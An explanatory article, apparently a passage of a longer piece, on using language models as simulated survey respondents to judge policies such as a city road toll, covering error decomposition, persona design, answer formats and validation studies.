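# Using simulated people to judge policies and futures they never live through

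## What it means to have simulated people judge an outcome

A simulated judge is a model, usually a large language model, whose output is used in place of the rating that a particular person or kind of person would give. Companies, researchers and some governments use simulated judges to rate products, policies and possible futures before anyone has lived with them. The methods come from survey research. A simulated judge works from a description of an outcome, so it can be wrong about what living with that outcome is like. Psychologists see the same problem in affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings.

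Suppose a city is considering charging drivers to enter the centre on weekdays, and the council wants to know whether residents would be content with the toll. An analyst writes a page describing the price, the hours, the exemptions and what the city would do with the money. She then has a language model play 1,000 different residents and rate the toll from 0 to 100 as each of them. She averages the ratings, as a pollster might, and gets 62. How useful that average is to the council depends on how the model produced the ratings and on what the council meant by "content".

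### How a language model answers as a person

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts it to assign sensible probabilities to what comes next, and it writes an answer by drawing from those probabilities, one word or piece of a word at a time. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the common way of using a language model as a survey respondent. The researcher gives the model background characteristics, such as age, gender and education, then describes a situation and asks how a person with those characteristics would respond.

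For the toll, the analyst might begin by describing a 58-year-old nurse who rents a flat in the outer suburbs and drives to night shifts. Researchers call this description a persona. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) note in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that a persona can range from a single demographic fact to the transcript of a two-hour interview. Below the persona, the analyst pastes the page about the toll, the question and the scale. The model continues the text with a number, say 35. The number comes from patterns in what people have written, including what people in such circumstances tend to write about tolls, taxes and getting to work, and no nurse is consulted. The analyst then swaps in the next persona and runs the model again.

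The thousand ratings together make a silicon sample, a set of simulated survey respondents that researchers analyse as if it were a human sample. Researchers hope to draw responses from a model as they would from a human population (*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, 2026). To test that hope, they usually copy a survey that real people have already answered. In *Tastes without distinction* (2026), for example, each persona matches the characteristics of a real respondent, and the model receives the same questions as that respondent. Some researchers skip the individual answers and instead ask the model for a probability on each answer option, or for the share of a population that would pick it, as Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues mention in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026).

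Calling simulated residents a "sample" can mislead, because simulating more of them does not bring the model's average closer to the real residents' average. If the analyst polled 1,000 real residents at random, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 3 percentage points either way, and polling more residents would shrink it. Simulated residents are all draws from one model, so increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 would only give a more precise estimate of that model's average.

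A simulation can also produce the right average for the wrong reasons. Chidichimo and colleagues, most of whom work for the simulation company Artificial Societies, give the example of a synthetic survey that correctly reproduces the share of residents who support a new data centre. That doesn't show that the simulation has captured who supports the project, why they do, what would change their minds or whether they would sign a petition. The average for the toll could likewise be right only because simulated drivers favour it too much and simulated cyclists too little.

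### Who uses simulated judges, and why

The obvious reasons to use simulated people instead of real ones are to save money and time. In slides for a National Academies workshop, the computer scientist Kristina Gligorić puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000. Kutzner and colleagues write that silicon sampling can cut months of fieldwork to a few days.

Market researchers already buy access to simulated people at scale. The Next Web (2026) reported that CVS Health, the American pharmacy chain, used 400,000 "agentic twins" from the startup Simile in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. In policy analysis the work looks more tentative. A Swedish project listed by NAISS (2026), the country's academic computing infrastructure, is testing whether simulated Europeans can show how the public would react to new measures on wolves, bears and lynx, because a new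 survey across the continent would cost too much. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a very small pilot with virtual stakeholders, whose output was at least a better start for a discussion than a blank page. AI developers can use simulated people too. Training a model to behave as people want takes many human preferences and judgements, and *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes synthetic populations replacing the people who used to supply them. Some alignment proposals go further and would use simulated people's judgements to choose between possible futures.

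The remaining reason, which matters most for those futures, is that some outcomes cannot be tried out first. A city can test a toll with a six-month pilot, but that is too short to test a pension reform that takes forty years to play out. Hullman and colleagues report that some researchers hope to use models in such settings, where no human answers exist, including to study future attitudes. Simulation also lets an analyst put the same persona in a city with the toll and in one without it, a comparison no human survey can make.

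Kutzner and colleagues separate three uses of simulated people that require different amounts of evidence: exploring, such as checking whether a question makes sense; substituting for a human sample in a comparison; and predicting how a population will respond to something new, such as the toll. They object that people often cite evidence from exploratory work to justify using simulated people for prediction. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab suggests that political parties also consider how much depends on the answer. Interviewed by Karpas for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Novelli accepts simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming but rejects them for deciding whether to enter an alliance.

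Courtney Kennedy, in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, argues that polls exist to give people a voice about what they are thinking and experiencing. Even a perfect simulation of residents would not give them that voice, because no one would have asked them.

### Three questions a judge can answer

"Would residents be content with the toll?" runs together three questions:

- Do residents approve of the toll now?
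- How do they expect to feel once it is in force?
- How will they feel about it, or judge it, after living with it?

A resident's opinion of a policy, her prediction of how she will feel living under it, and her actual experience of it can differ without contradiction. She may approve of a toll that she expects to resent every morning, because she thinks the children near the ring road deserve cleaner air. She may then find that she hardly notices the toll.

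*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of the "utility" of an outcome. Decision utility is the weight the outcome carries in a person's decisions, which economists infer from the person's choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or displeasure the person feels while living through the outcome, which is how the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the word. In the paper's example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between them. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him, even though their experienced utility differs greatly.

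The question about expected feelings measures what Kahneman and colleagues call predicted utility, a belief about experienced utility. Approval is closer to decision utility, which is inferred from choices, but a survey answer is only a stand-in for a choice. People can approve of a toll in a survey without having to pay it, and Kutzner and colleagues point out that people say they would pay more than their actual choices reveal.

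Even the question about life afterwards has two parts, because how people feel during an experience can differ from how they judge it later. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial with 682 patients undergoing a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. For a random half of them, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came just before. These patients endured more discomfort overall but rated the whole procedure better afterwards. People could likewise find the tolls mildly irritating many times over a year and still judge them favourably at the end. The council has to decide in advance whether it wants to know how people feel during the year or how they judge it afterwards.

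### Splitting the error in two

Let S be the average rating that simulated residents give to a description of the outcome. Let J be the average rating that real residents give to the same description, and E the average rating given by people who live with the outcome. All three ratings use the same scale and, as far as tense allows, the same question. Then

S − E = (S − J) + (J − E)

The left side is the total error of the simulated verdict as a prediction of life with the toll. S − J, the simulation gap, is how far the simulated judges' verdict differs from that of real people who read the same page. J − E, the experience gap, is how far the verdict of people who read the page differs from that of people who live with the toll. The equation is trivial, since it only adds and subtracts J, but it separates two gaps that have different causes and remedies. A better model or a richer persona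 may shrink the simulation gap, but neither reduces the experience gap, because real residents who read the same page have that gap too.

The numbers below are invented.

| Invented case | S | J | E | Simulation gap (S − J) | Experience gap (J − E) | Total error (S − E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road toll | 62 | 45 | 58 | +17 | −13 | +4 |
| Road toll, perfect simulation | 45 | 45 | 58 | 0 | −13 | −13 |
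| Tram line that disappoints | 80 | 63 | 50 | +17 | +13 | +30 |

The simulated residents are 17 points more favourable to the toll than the real ones, who underrate life with it by 13 points. These errors nearly cancel, so the prediction of 62 is only 4 points above the actual 58. An analyst who compared only those two numbers would conclude that the method works. Suppose she then applies it to a tram line that real residents overrate by 13 points before it opens. If the simulated residents are again 17 points more favourable than the real ones, the errors add up and the prediction is 30 points too high.

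In the middle row, the analyst has improved the model until it reproduces the residents' answers perfectly, yet her prediction of life with the toll is now off by 13 points instead of 4. The total error is small when both kinds of gap are small, but it can also be small because two large gaps cancel. Errors can also cancel within an average. If half the residents overrate the toll by 30 points and half underrate it by 30, the average experience gap is zero even though every resident's forecast is wrong.

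The analyst could also ask the model directly how this nurse would rate the toll after a year of paying it. S is then an estimate of E, and a difference from J is no longer an error in itself. The model might even predict E better than the residents do, since its training text may include accounts from cities that already have tolls. Whether it does is an empirical question, and comparing its ratings with residents' forecasts would not answer it.

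A city can measure J before it decides anything by showing the page to a few hundred residents, so the simulation gap is the easier one to study. Researchers already disagree about its size. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, while Gallup found its first results close enough to human answers to keep testing. The city can measure E only once the toll is running, or take it from another city, whose toll and residents may differ. E can't be measured for an outcome nobody has lived with.

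Kutzner and colleagues describe similar gaps for simulations meant to predict what people do. They observe that testing these simulations against laboratory behaviour leaves two gaps, one between the simulation and people and one between the laboratory and the field. They accept self-reports as the proper target when the question concerns well-being or public support, as it does with the toll.

Some of the measured difference between J and E may have nothing to do with experience. People's answers depend on the questionnaire. In one result that Kutzner and colleagues cite, answers about life in general and about one domain of life correlated at about .32 when the general question came first and .67 when it came second. The surveys before and after the toll therefore need the same questions in the same order. They also need the same people, as far as possible, because if the residents who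 hate the toll most move away, E rises without anyone changing their mind.

### What the experience gap contains

Even without those artefacts, people's rating of a described life can differ from the rating they would give if they lived it, for several reasons. One is that the description may leave out facts or get them wrong. For example, it might omit that the toll would pay for a night bus, or include a drop in traffic that never happens.

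Residents who have every fact can also mispredict their feelings. According to Kahneman and Sugden (2005), people underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances. They also exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to, which psychologists call the focusing illusion. Someone reading a page about a toll may therefore overestimate how much it will affect her feelings a year later, when she will mostly be thinking about other things.

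Living with an outcome can also change what people value. Kahneman and colleagues mention people who learn to like coffee or chili peppers, or who acquire a passion for opera. A resident who never cared about quiet streets may come to care once she lives on one. Her earlier rating got no facts wrong, and it need not have misjudged how she would feel by the standards she had then, but her standards have since changed.

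Suppose, again with invented figures, that the toll's experience gap of −13 consists of −4 from missing facts, −6 from mistaken forecasts and −3 from changed values. Correcting the first two, which are plain errors, would raise the residents' rating from 45 to 55. Whether the council should then aim for 55 or 58 depends on whose values count, which no survey can settle. One reason to choose 58 is that people who live with a toll know something about it that a written description can't convey. But people also get used to losses. A man who used to drive across town to see his sister every week, and now goes once a month, may say after a few years that the toll doesn't bother him. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already made experienced utility a relevant standard.

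## Building the simulated judges and writing the description they read

The simulation gap depends partly on choices the analyst makes before the model produces any ratings. She picks a population, finds or writes a text about each person, describes the toll, words the question and decides how to turn the output into numbers. Two analysts who use the same model to judge the same toll can reach different verdicts because they made different choices at one of these steps.

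### From a population to a table of ratings

The analyst first has to decide whose verdict the council wants. City residents and people who drive into the centre are different populations, and a commuter from the next town belongs only to the second. She then needs a list of people with the right mix of ages, jobs, addresses and car ownership, and the safest way to get one is to copy whole records from a real survey. If she drew each trait separately from the correct citywide percentages, she would lose the link between living far out and needing a car, and she would get a few implausible people, such as 19-year-old pensioners.

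When individual records aren't available, researchers can draw personas from a group's overall demographic distribution, as Sun and colleagues (2024) did in work summarised by the online review *AI-generated survey data*. The method worked for the 2020 American presidential vote, where about 200 simulated voters were enough for a stable estimate, but it reproduced the answers to only one of ten other survey questions.

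She may also have to weight the ratings by district population. If she uses 500 residents from every district of the city, a plain average will count a small district as heavily as a large one. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, took 500 people from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey. That suits comparisons between countries, but a plain average across them would have the same problem.

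The analyst now puts persona, description and question into a prompt, the text she sends to the model. A short one for the nurse might read:

> Answer as the person described here would.
>
> Person: a 58-year-old woman who works as a nurse and rents a flat in the outer suburbs. She works three night shifts a week at the central hospital and drives home on weekday mornings at about 7.30.
>
> Plan: from March, anyone who drives in the city centre between 6 am and 7 pm on a weekday pays £5 for that day. Hospital staff pay the full price. The money will fund a night bus, which starts a year later. The charge has no end date.
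>
> Question: how satisfied do you expect to be with this charge once it has been in force for a year? Reply with a whole number from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely) and nothing else.

This question asks for a forecast, not for approval.

Suchecki and Florès sent every question in a separate call with no record of earlier ones, so that one answer could not influence the next. Someone using very long personas may prefer to ask several questions per call, because each call resends the whole persona.

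The analyst then has to convert the replies into answers she can count. Suchecki and Florès wrote a program that accepted exact or unambiguous near matches to the answer options and counted everything else as missing. It rejected only 18 of 210,000 answers from one model. But when Chidichimo and colleagues gave the model Gemma the personality item "Tell the truth" to rate, 478 of 512 requests produced no rating, which an analyst who looked only at the average of the other 34 would not notice. Gemma apparently treated the item as an instruction and replied with a request for a phrase to rate.

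### What to tell the model about each person

The classic method builds each simulated person from a handful of demographic facts. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, short backstories taken from real respondents to the American National Election Studies and had it state each person's vote. Across three presidential elections, according to *AI-generated survey data*, the simulated votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the real ones. The method did worst on political independents, which suggests that it did well overall because a few facts about a person's politics are nearly enough to predict their vote in American elections. No such fact predicts what a nurse thinks of a road toll.

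Demographic prompts are still the cheapest option, and they need no new data. The alternatives give the model more information about each person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest direct comparison. In the study, 1,052 American adults each spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer. It asked 99 scripted questions, from "tell me the story of your life" to views on current issues, and made up about 80 follow-up questions as it went. Participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality test, five economic games played for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

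To simulate a participant, the researchers put the transcript, about 6,500 words of the person's own speech, into the prompt and had the model answer the survey as that person. The second round of surveys showed them how much agreement to expect, since people don't always repeat their own answers. This gives a measure called normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (model's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with themselves two weeks later)

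If the model matches 68% of a woman's answers and she repeats 80% of her answers when asked again, its normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The first version of the work, posted in 2024, used GPT-4o. GPT-4o's normalised accuracy was also 0.85 with interviews, compared with 0.71 with demographic prompts and 0.70 with prompts containing a short self-description. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and tests it on 150 survey questions, on which participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. The last column below shows each result divided by 79.5%.

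| What the model received | Answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| No model: everyone gets the most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Interview and survey answers, model fine-tuned | 75.2% | 0.95 |

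The top row is the baseline for reading the others, because predicting the same answer for all 1,052 people on each question is enough to get a normalised accuracy of 0.75. Demographic prompts score barely higher. Scores can also exceed 1.0. Suppose a man answers a question at random, saying yes nine times in ten and no otherwise. His answers on two occasions would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicts yes would match him 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90/0.82, or 1.10.

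Park and colleagues looked into why interviews help. Sometimes the transcript contains the answer, and sometimes the model can infer it, for example that a participant who has been on disability benefits for 17 years has no supervisor at work. The person's manner of speaking contributes little, since bullet-point summaries of the interviews did almost as well (68.7%). When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, which preserved about three quarters of the gain over demographics. An analyst who can't run two-hour interviews might get much of the benefit from half an hour.

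Park and two coauthors of the paper later founded Simile, which supplied CVS with its simulated customers. They collected the data before founding the company but revised the paper afterwards.

Collecting interviews is the expensive part; participants received $60 for the first round. *InterviewSim* (2026) avoids this cost by using interviews already in the public domain, but no such interviews exist for most nurses.

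Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on real people's answers, so that its outputs move closer to theirs. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, fine-tuning brought the model's predicted answers 26% closer to the human distribution. When the model had trained on some conditions of a study and predicted the others, the improvement was 71%.

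For the toll, the second figure would apply if the council had already asked residents about charges of £3 and £8 and wanted to know about £5. The first is the better guide for a proposal unlike anything in the training data. The bottom row of the table is less relevant still, because Park and colleagues trained that model on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. A council with hundreds of residents' answers about its own toll already has a good estimate of J. Fine-tuning doesn't make up for thin personas either. The same model reached only 62.2% when fine-tuned with demographic facts alone.

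### Why more detail does not always help

Park and colleagues also found that in the economic games, interviews and survey answers brought the model no closer to people's choices than demographics had, probably because the interviews had little to do with the games. Claude found a basis in the transcript for inferring how someone would play in about 5% of cases, whereas the transcript stated or implied the answer to 41% of survey questions.

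Relevance may also explain why studies disagree about the value of past survey answers. These added about nine points in Park's comparison, but Suchecki and Florès cite a large study by Peng and colleagues (2026) in which simulations built from more than 500 of each person's answers scored 0.748, against 0.746 for demographics alone. Park's model had access to a person's answers to neighbouring questions in the same survey, such as their view on sex between teenagers when the target was their view on sex before marriage. For the toll, ten questions about how someone gets to work would probably help more than 500 about other subjects.

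The choice of model matters too. Chidichimo and colleagues gave nine models a person's earlier survey answers and a summary of that person's self-description. Compared with giving the models demographics, this cut Gemini's error by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Claude's by almost 0.03, but raised Mistral's slightly.

Detail also creates a deeper problem, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination: a persona's listed attributes account for more variation in models' answers than in real people's. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents, each with 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age, health and household income, and 21 personal values such as "caring for nature". Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then answered 15 attitude questions as each person. The attributes accounted for 19% of the variance (the spread) in the real people's answers. In the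 models' answers, they accounted for variation equal to 62% and 47% of the human variance, or 3.2 and 2.4 times as much.

The models' answers followed the persona text far more closely than real people's answers follow their own profiles. Two nurses can be the same age, live in the same suburb and say they care about nature, and one may still loathe the toll because of a row with the council over a parking fine. The model gives the answer that fits the profile. The models' answers correlated with those of the actual person at only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini), while a simple regression on the same 31 attributes, fitted to human answers, reached 0.44. Asking the model again doesn't recover these individual differences, as repeated runs of GPT-5-mini varied only 12% as much as real people do once the attributes are taken into account.

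The models also relied on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, the line about caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% among real people, for whom the country they lived in mattered more. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential attributes for each question, the variation produced by the persona fell by about half, and the model relied more heavily on the remaining attributes.

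Each line added to a persona can make it more precise, but the model may also give that line too much weight. If the nurse's persona mentions that she cares about clean air, the model may rate clean air instead of the toll. An analyst can check for this by deleting the line, running the persona again and seeing how far the rating moves.

Two objections could weaken this result. Human answers are noisy, which makes people look less predictable than they are, but Suchecki and Florès calculate that noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to close the gap with GPT-5-mini. Prompt order is a stronger objection. The 21 values always came last, right before the question, and the researchers never tried another order, so position may explain some of the model's reliance on them. Florès also founded a company that sells synthetic samples, though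 the finding does little to promote them.

Park's results suggest that over-determination can be avoided. When Claude had only demographic facts, its answers agreed with the real person's 61% of the time and with those of a simulation that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time. When it had interviews and survey answers, agreement with the person rose to 73% and agreement with the uninformed simulation fell to 64%. Rich material can bring the model's answers closer to the individual's if it is relevant to the question.

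### A number, a distribution or free text

Asking for a number, as the nurse's prompt does, is the simplest format and often the worst. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier, Rismal and colleagues tested this format on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human answers in all. Participants had rated how likely they were to buy each product, from 1 to 5, and mostly chose 4 or 5. GPT-4o, playing the same kinds of people, usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5.

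The analyst can instead ask for a probability on each answer, such as a 20% chance that the nurse chooses 1 and a 35% chance of 2. This keeps information that a single number would lose. It also avoids a known weakness of models trained to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues (2026), cited by Suchecki and Florès, found that these models repeatedly gave the same answer for the same persona on more than half of the questions in an opinion benchmark. The analyst must be clear whether she wants the probabilities for this nurse or the shares among all nurses like her, since a model could be right about one and wrong about the other.

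The last option lets the model write a sentence or two, which the analyst converts to a rating on the scale. Maier and colleagues do this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning so that similar texts get similar lists. They write one reference statement for each of the scale's five points, from a firm refusal to a firm intention to buy. A program compares the model's reply with each statement and gives more probability to the ratings whose statements are closer in meaning. A lukewarm reply might come out mostly as a 3, with some weight on 2 and 4. Because the choice of reference statements affects the result, the researchers average the results from six sets of statements.

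They judged each format in two ways. One was how closely the distribution of ratings resembled the human one, where 1 means identical. The other was how well the simulated averages tracked which products people preferred, as a share of the best correlation that the noise in the human data allows. GPT-4o's results were:

| Answer format | Resemblance to human ratings | Share of attainable correlation |
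|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 80% |
| Free text, rated by a second run of the model | 0.72 | 85% |
| Free text, compared with reference statements | 0.88 | 90% |

Resemblance improved greatly, while ranking improved modestly. Another run shows why an analyst needs both measures. Removing all demographic facts from the prompt made Gemini's ratings resemble the human ones more closely (0.91), but cut its share of the attainable correlation from 92% to 50%. The model rated everything highly, as the real participants did, and became worse at telling good products from bad.

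All the authors work for the consultancy PyMC Labs or for Colgate-Palmolive, which has an interest in cheaper product tests. The models are from 2024 and early 2025. The products' average ratings varied by only about 0.1 around 4.0. There is less reason to trust the method for tolls, where people disagree more and the reference statements would be harder to write.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Open for Opinion?* that free-text answers also let a researcher see how the model interpreted the question. If the nurse's reply welcomes the new night bus on her way home, the analyst knows that the model overlooked either the year's delay or the fact that she travels in the morning. The number 62 alone would not have revealed the mistake. Only 11 of the 53 simulation studies that Ma and colleagues checked included any free text.

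### The description as an instrument

Everything the judges know about the toll comes from one page, so it should be written as carefully as a survey question. It should cover at least four things.

- Everyday life: what happens on an ordinary weekday, such as who drives, who switches to the bus and how long the trip takes.
- Duration: when the toll starts, whether it ends and when each benefit arrives. A night bus that starts a year late is a different offer from one that starts on the same day.
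- Costs: what a person pays in total. "£5 a day" sounds small, but the nurse would pay about £700 a year.
- Who bears the costs: who pays in full, who is exempt and who gets the cleaner air. An average resident pays very little if most residents never drive into the centre.

The analyst can leave the model to work out the £700 from the nurse's shifts, or she can calculate it herself and add it to the page. If she adds it, the real residents whose ratings she compares with the model's need their own totals too. Otherwise, part of the simulation gap will arise because the model was given a total and the residents were not.

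A page that describes only the toll also makes the toll look like the main fact of life in the city. This invites the focusing illusion in human readers. A model likewise has no other details of the day to consider, and the leaning that Suchecki and Florès measured gives reason to expect its answer to follow whatever the text presents. One remedy is to describe a whole day, with the night shift, the drive home, the £5 toll, breakfast and a phone call with a sister, so that the toll takes up about as much of the page as it would of the day. But a pleasant breakfast can raise the rating for reasons unrelated to the toll. The analyst should therefore write the same day twice, with and without the toll, and compare the ratings.

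Ratings can also depend on who appears to be speaking. Chidichimo and colleagues used an experiment in which people rated policy arguments from 0 to 10 while the researchers varied who had supposedly made them. Changing the speaker moved human ratings by 0.52 points on average. The models' estimates of these shifts were off by 0.23 points for Grok, the most accurate, and 1.10 for Claude, the least accurate. Unless the council wants to test the effect of the source, "the mayor's bold plan" should become "the plan".

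To measure the effect of wording, the analyst can write two versions with identical facts. Version A might say that drivers "pay £5" and version B that they "lose £5". She gives both to the same personas in separate calls, subtracts one rating from the other for each persona and averages the differences. She also runs version A twice, because ratings vary between runs; in Suchecki and Florès's repeat test, 29.5% of answer pairs from identical prompts differed. If version A averages 62, then 61 on the second run, while version B averages 50, the wording changes the average by about 12 points, so the council shouldn't treat 62 as the residents' view of the toll.

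That test shows only how the model responds to wording, and people respond differently. Chidichimo and colleagues found that people gave the same answer to a paraphrased question about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. On another question, reversing the order of the answer options changed the share of people choosing one answer by 4.4 percentage points. The same change moved that share by half a point or less for three of the models and by more than 10 points for Mistral.

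The analyst therefore also needs real readers. She can give version A to 200 randomly chosen residents and version B to another 200. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the two averages will be uncertain by about 5 points either way. If that difference is 2 points, the simulated residents' 12-point drop is mostly an effect of the word "lose" on the model, and the simulation gap depends on which version the analyst wrote.

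## Checking simulated answers against real survey answers

The analyst has to show her page to real residents to measure the simulation gap for the toll. Researchers who want to know how well the method works in general usually give simulated people the questions from an existing survey and compare the answers, which is cheaper than running a new one. In recent tests, some errors were no larger than those of a second human poll, while some predictions were worse than assuming that people split evenly among the options. The tests used different models and questions, and the researchers also compared different things.

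### Four kinds of match

Simulated answers can match real ones in four respects. A model that predicted every person's answers exactly would match in all four, but no model comes close. An imperfect model can match in any one respect and fail in the other three.

- The average: how far the simulated mean is from the real one. For the toll, this is the simulation gap, S − J. When people choose among options, researchers compare the percentage choosing each option.
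- The spread: how much people differ from one another. One measure divides the standard deviation of the simulated ratings by that of the real ones, so a result below 1 means that the simulated residents agree with each other too much. Another, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of points by which someone would have to move the simulated ratings to turn their distribution into the real one.
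- Individual answers: how often the model gives the same answer as the real person, or by how many points it misses. Either figure needs a simple baseline next to it, such as the score from giving everyone the most common answer.
- Relations between answers: whether people who say one thing also tend to say another. Correlations measure this. So do regression coefficients, which estimate how much a rating changes with age, for example, when income and the other factors in the analysis stay the same.

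In this invented example, five residents rate the toll and the city's buses from 0 to 100, and a model rates both while simulating each resident.

| Resident | Toll, real | Toll, simulated | Buses, real | Buses, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 10 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Plumber | 30 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Student | 40 | 45 | 60 | 50 |
| Pensioner | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Cyclist | 85 | 40 | 80 | 55 |
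| Average | 45 | 45 | 50 | 50 |

The averages agree exactly, so the simulation gap is zero, but the other comparisons show large differences. The simulated toll ratings have only 17% of the real standard deviation, and their Wasserstein distance from the real ratings is 18 points. The model's predictions of individual residents' toll ratings are off by 26 points on average, whereas predicting 45 for everyone would be off by 22. Real residents who like the buses tend to like the toll (a correlation of 0.76), while simulated residents who like the buses tend to dislike it (−0.82).

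This simulation gives the council the right average, though by luck. To know how many residents will be furious, the council also needs the spread of ratings. Two of the five real residents rate the toll at 30 or below, but no simulated resident does. To know which residents object, the council needs to see how ratings relate to residents' characteristics.

### Averages and spreads

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SIMBENCH*, ran the broadest test, with 45 models and 20 datasets that range from opinion surveys to gambles and moral dilemmas. Most of the models did not play individuals. They read a description of a group and estimated what percentage of it chose each option. The score compares the model's error with that of a guess that gives every option an equal share:

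score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / equal shares' distance from people)

The distance is the percentage of answers that would have to move to another option to make the two distributions the same. Suppose people split 60/30/10 over three options. Equal shares are 26.7 points away from that, and a model that predicts 50/30/20 is 10 points away, so it scores 100 × (1 − 10/26.7), or about 62. (Hu and colleagues actually divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really do split evenly.)

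The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, meaning their predictions were worse than giving every answer an equal share. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, but letting a model reason at length before answering made almost no difference.

The tests closest to commercial practice come from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in showing that simulated ones fail. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compares simulated answers with those of 2,000 American adults. GPT-5.2 answered as each person, based on a paragraph of facts that included their party and 2024 vote. Over 52 questions, the simulated percentage for an answer option differed from the real one by 14.5 points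 on average. The error was smallest for politics (12.1 points) and largest for health care (23.4). Morris and Leff left questions that let people tick several boxes out of the average because the model did so badly on them. It never ticked 24 of the 77 boxes, including one that 40% of people had ticked.

That test asked for one answer per persona, which is often the worst format. For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the strongest version they could. They took 1,000 adults from census records and used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, past vote, view of their finances and source of news. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for every possible answer. The average error over 16 questions fell to 6.6 points. The error was 2.1 points for approval of President Trump and 1.8 for voting intention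 in congressional elections, about the same as would be expected from a new poll of 1,000 real people. It was 11.0 points for a question on a federal budget trade-off and 12.8 for how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

Researchers with no surveys to sell report similarly mixed results, so Verasight's commercial interest doesn't explain these errors. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, using data from 63 countries for the latter. They measured the distance between the overall distributions of simulated and real answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For the American answers in the General Social Survey,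 the distance was 0.06 to 0.09 when the models picked one answer per persona, but only 0.01 to 0.02 when they gave probabilities for each persona's possible answers. On the World Values Survey, switching to probabilities reduced the distance from a range of 0.23 to 0.38 to about 0.04 for the two models that reliably gave valid answers in both formats.

The format matters so much because single answers lose the variation among people. Suppose 70% of nurses in the outer suburbs oppose the toll. The best guess about any one nurse is that she opposes it, so a model that gives only its best guess for each will report 100% opposition. A model that gives each nurse a 70% probability of opposing the toll preserves the 30% who don't.

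Conventional statistical methods can also lose variation. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with a random forest, a standard prediction method that learns from real answers. On average, the language models' answers had 67% to 85% of the human standard deviation, and the random forest's had 72%. The loss was far worse on some questions. When asked whether a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections would be good, the language models gave answers with only 32% to 46% of the human standard deviation.

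### Individual answers

Chen and colleagues used a lookup table as their main baseline for individual accuracy. It predicts that a person will give the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. They built the table from half of the survey data and tested it on the other half.

| Method | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
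| Best language model | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Worst language model | 49.6% | 17.0% |

On American attitudes, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied with the table. A logistic regression on the same demographics beat both with 62.2%. On values around the world, every model lost badly. Many of those questions use a ten-point scale, where an exact match is hard, but giving partial credit for near misses did not put the models ahead.

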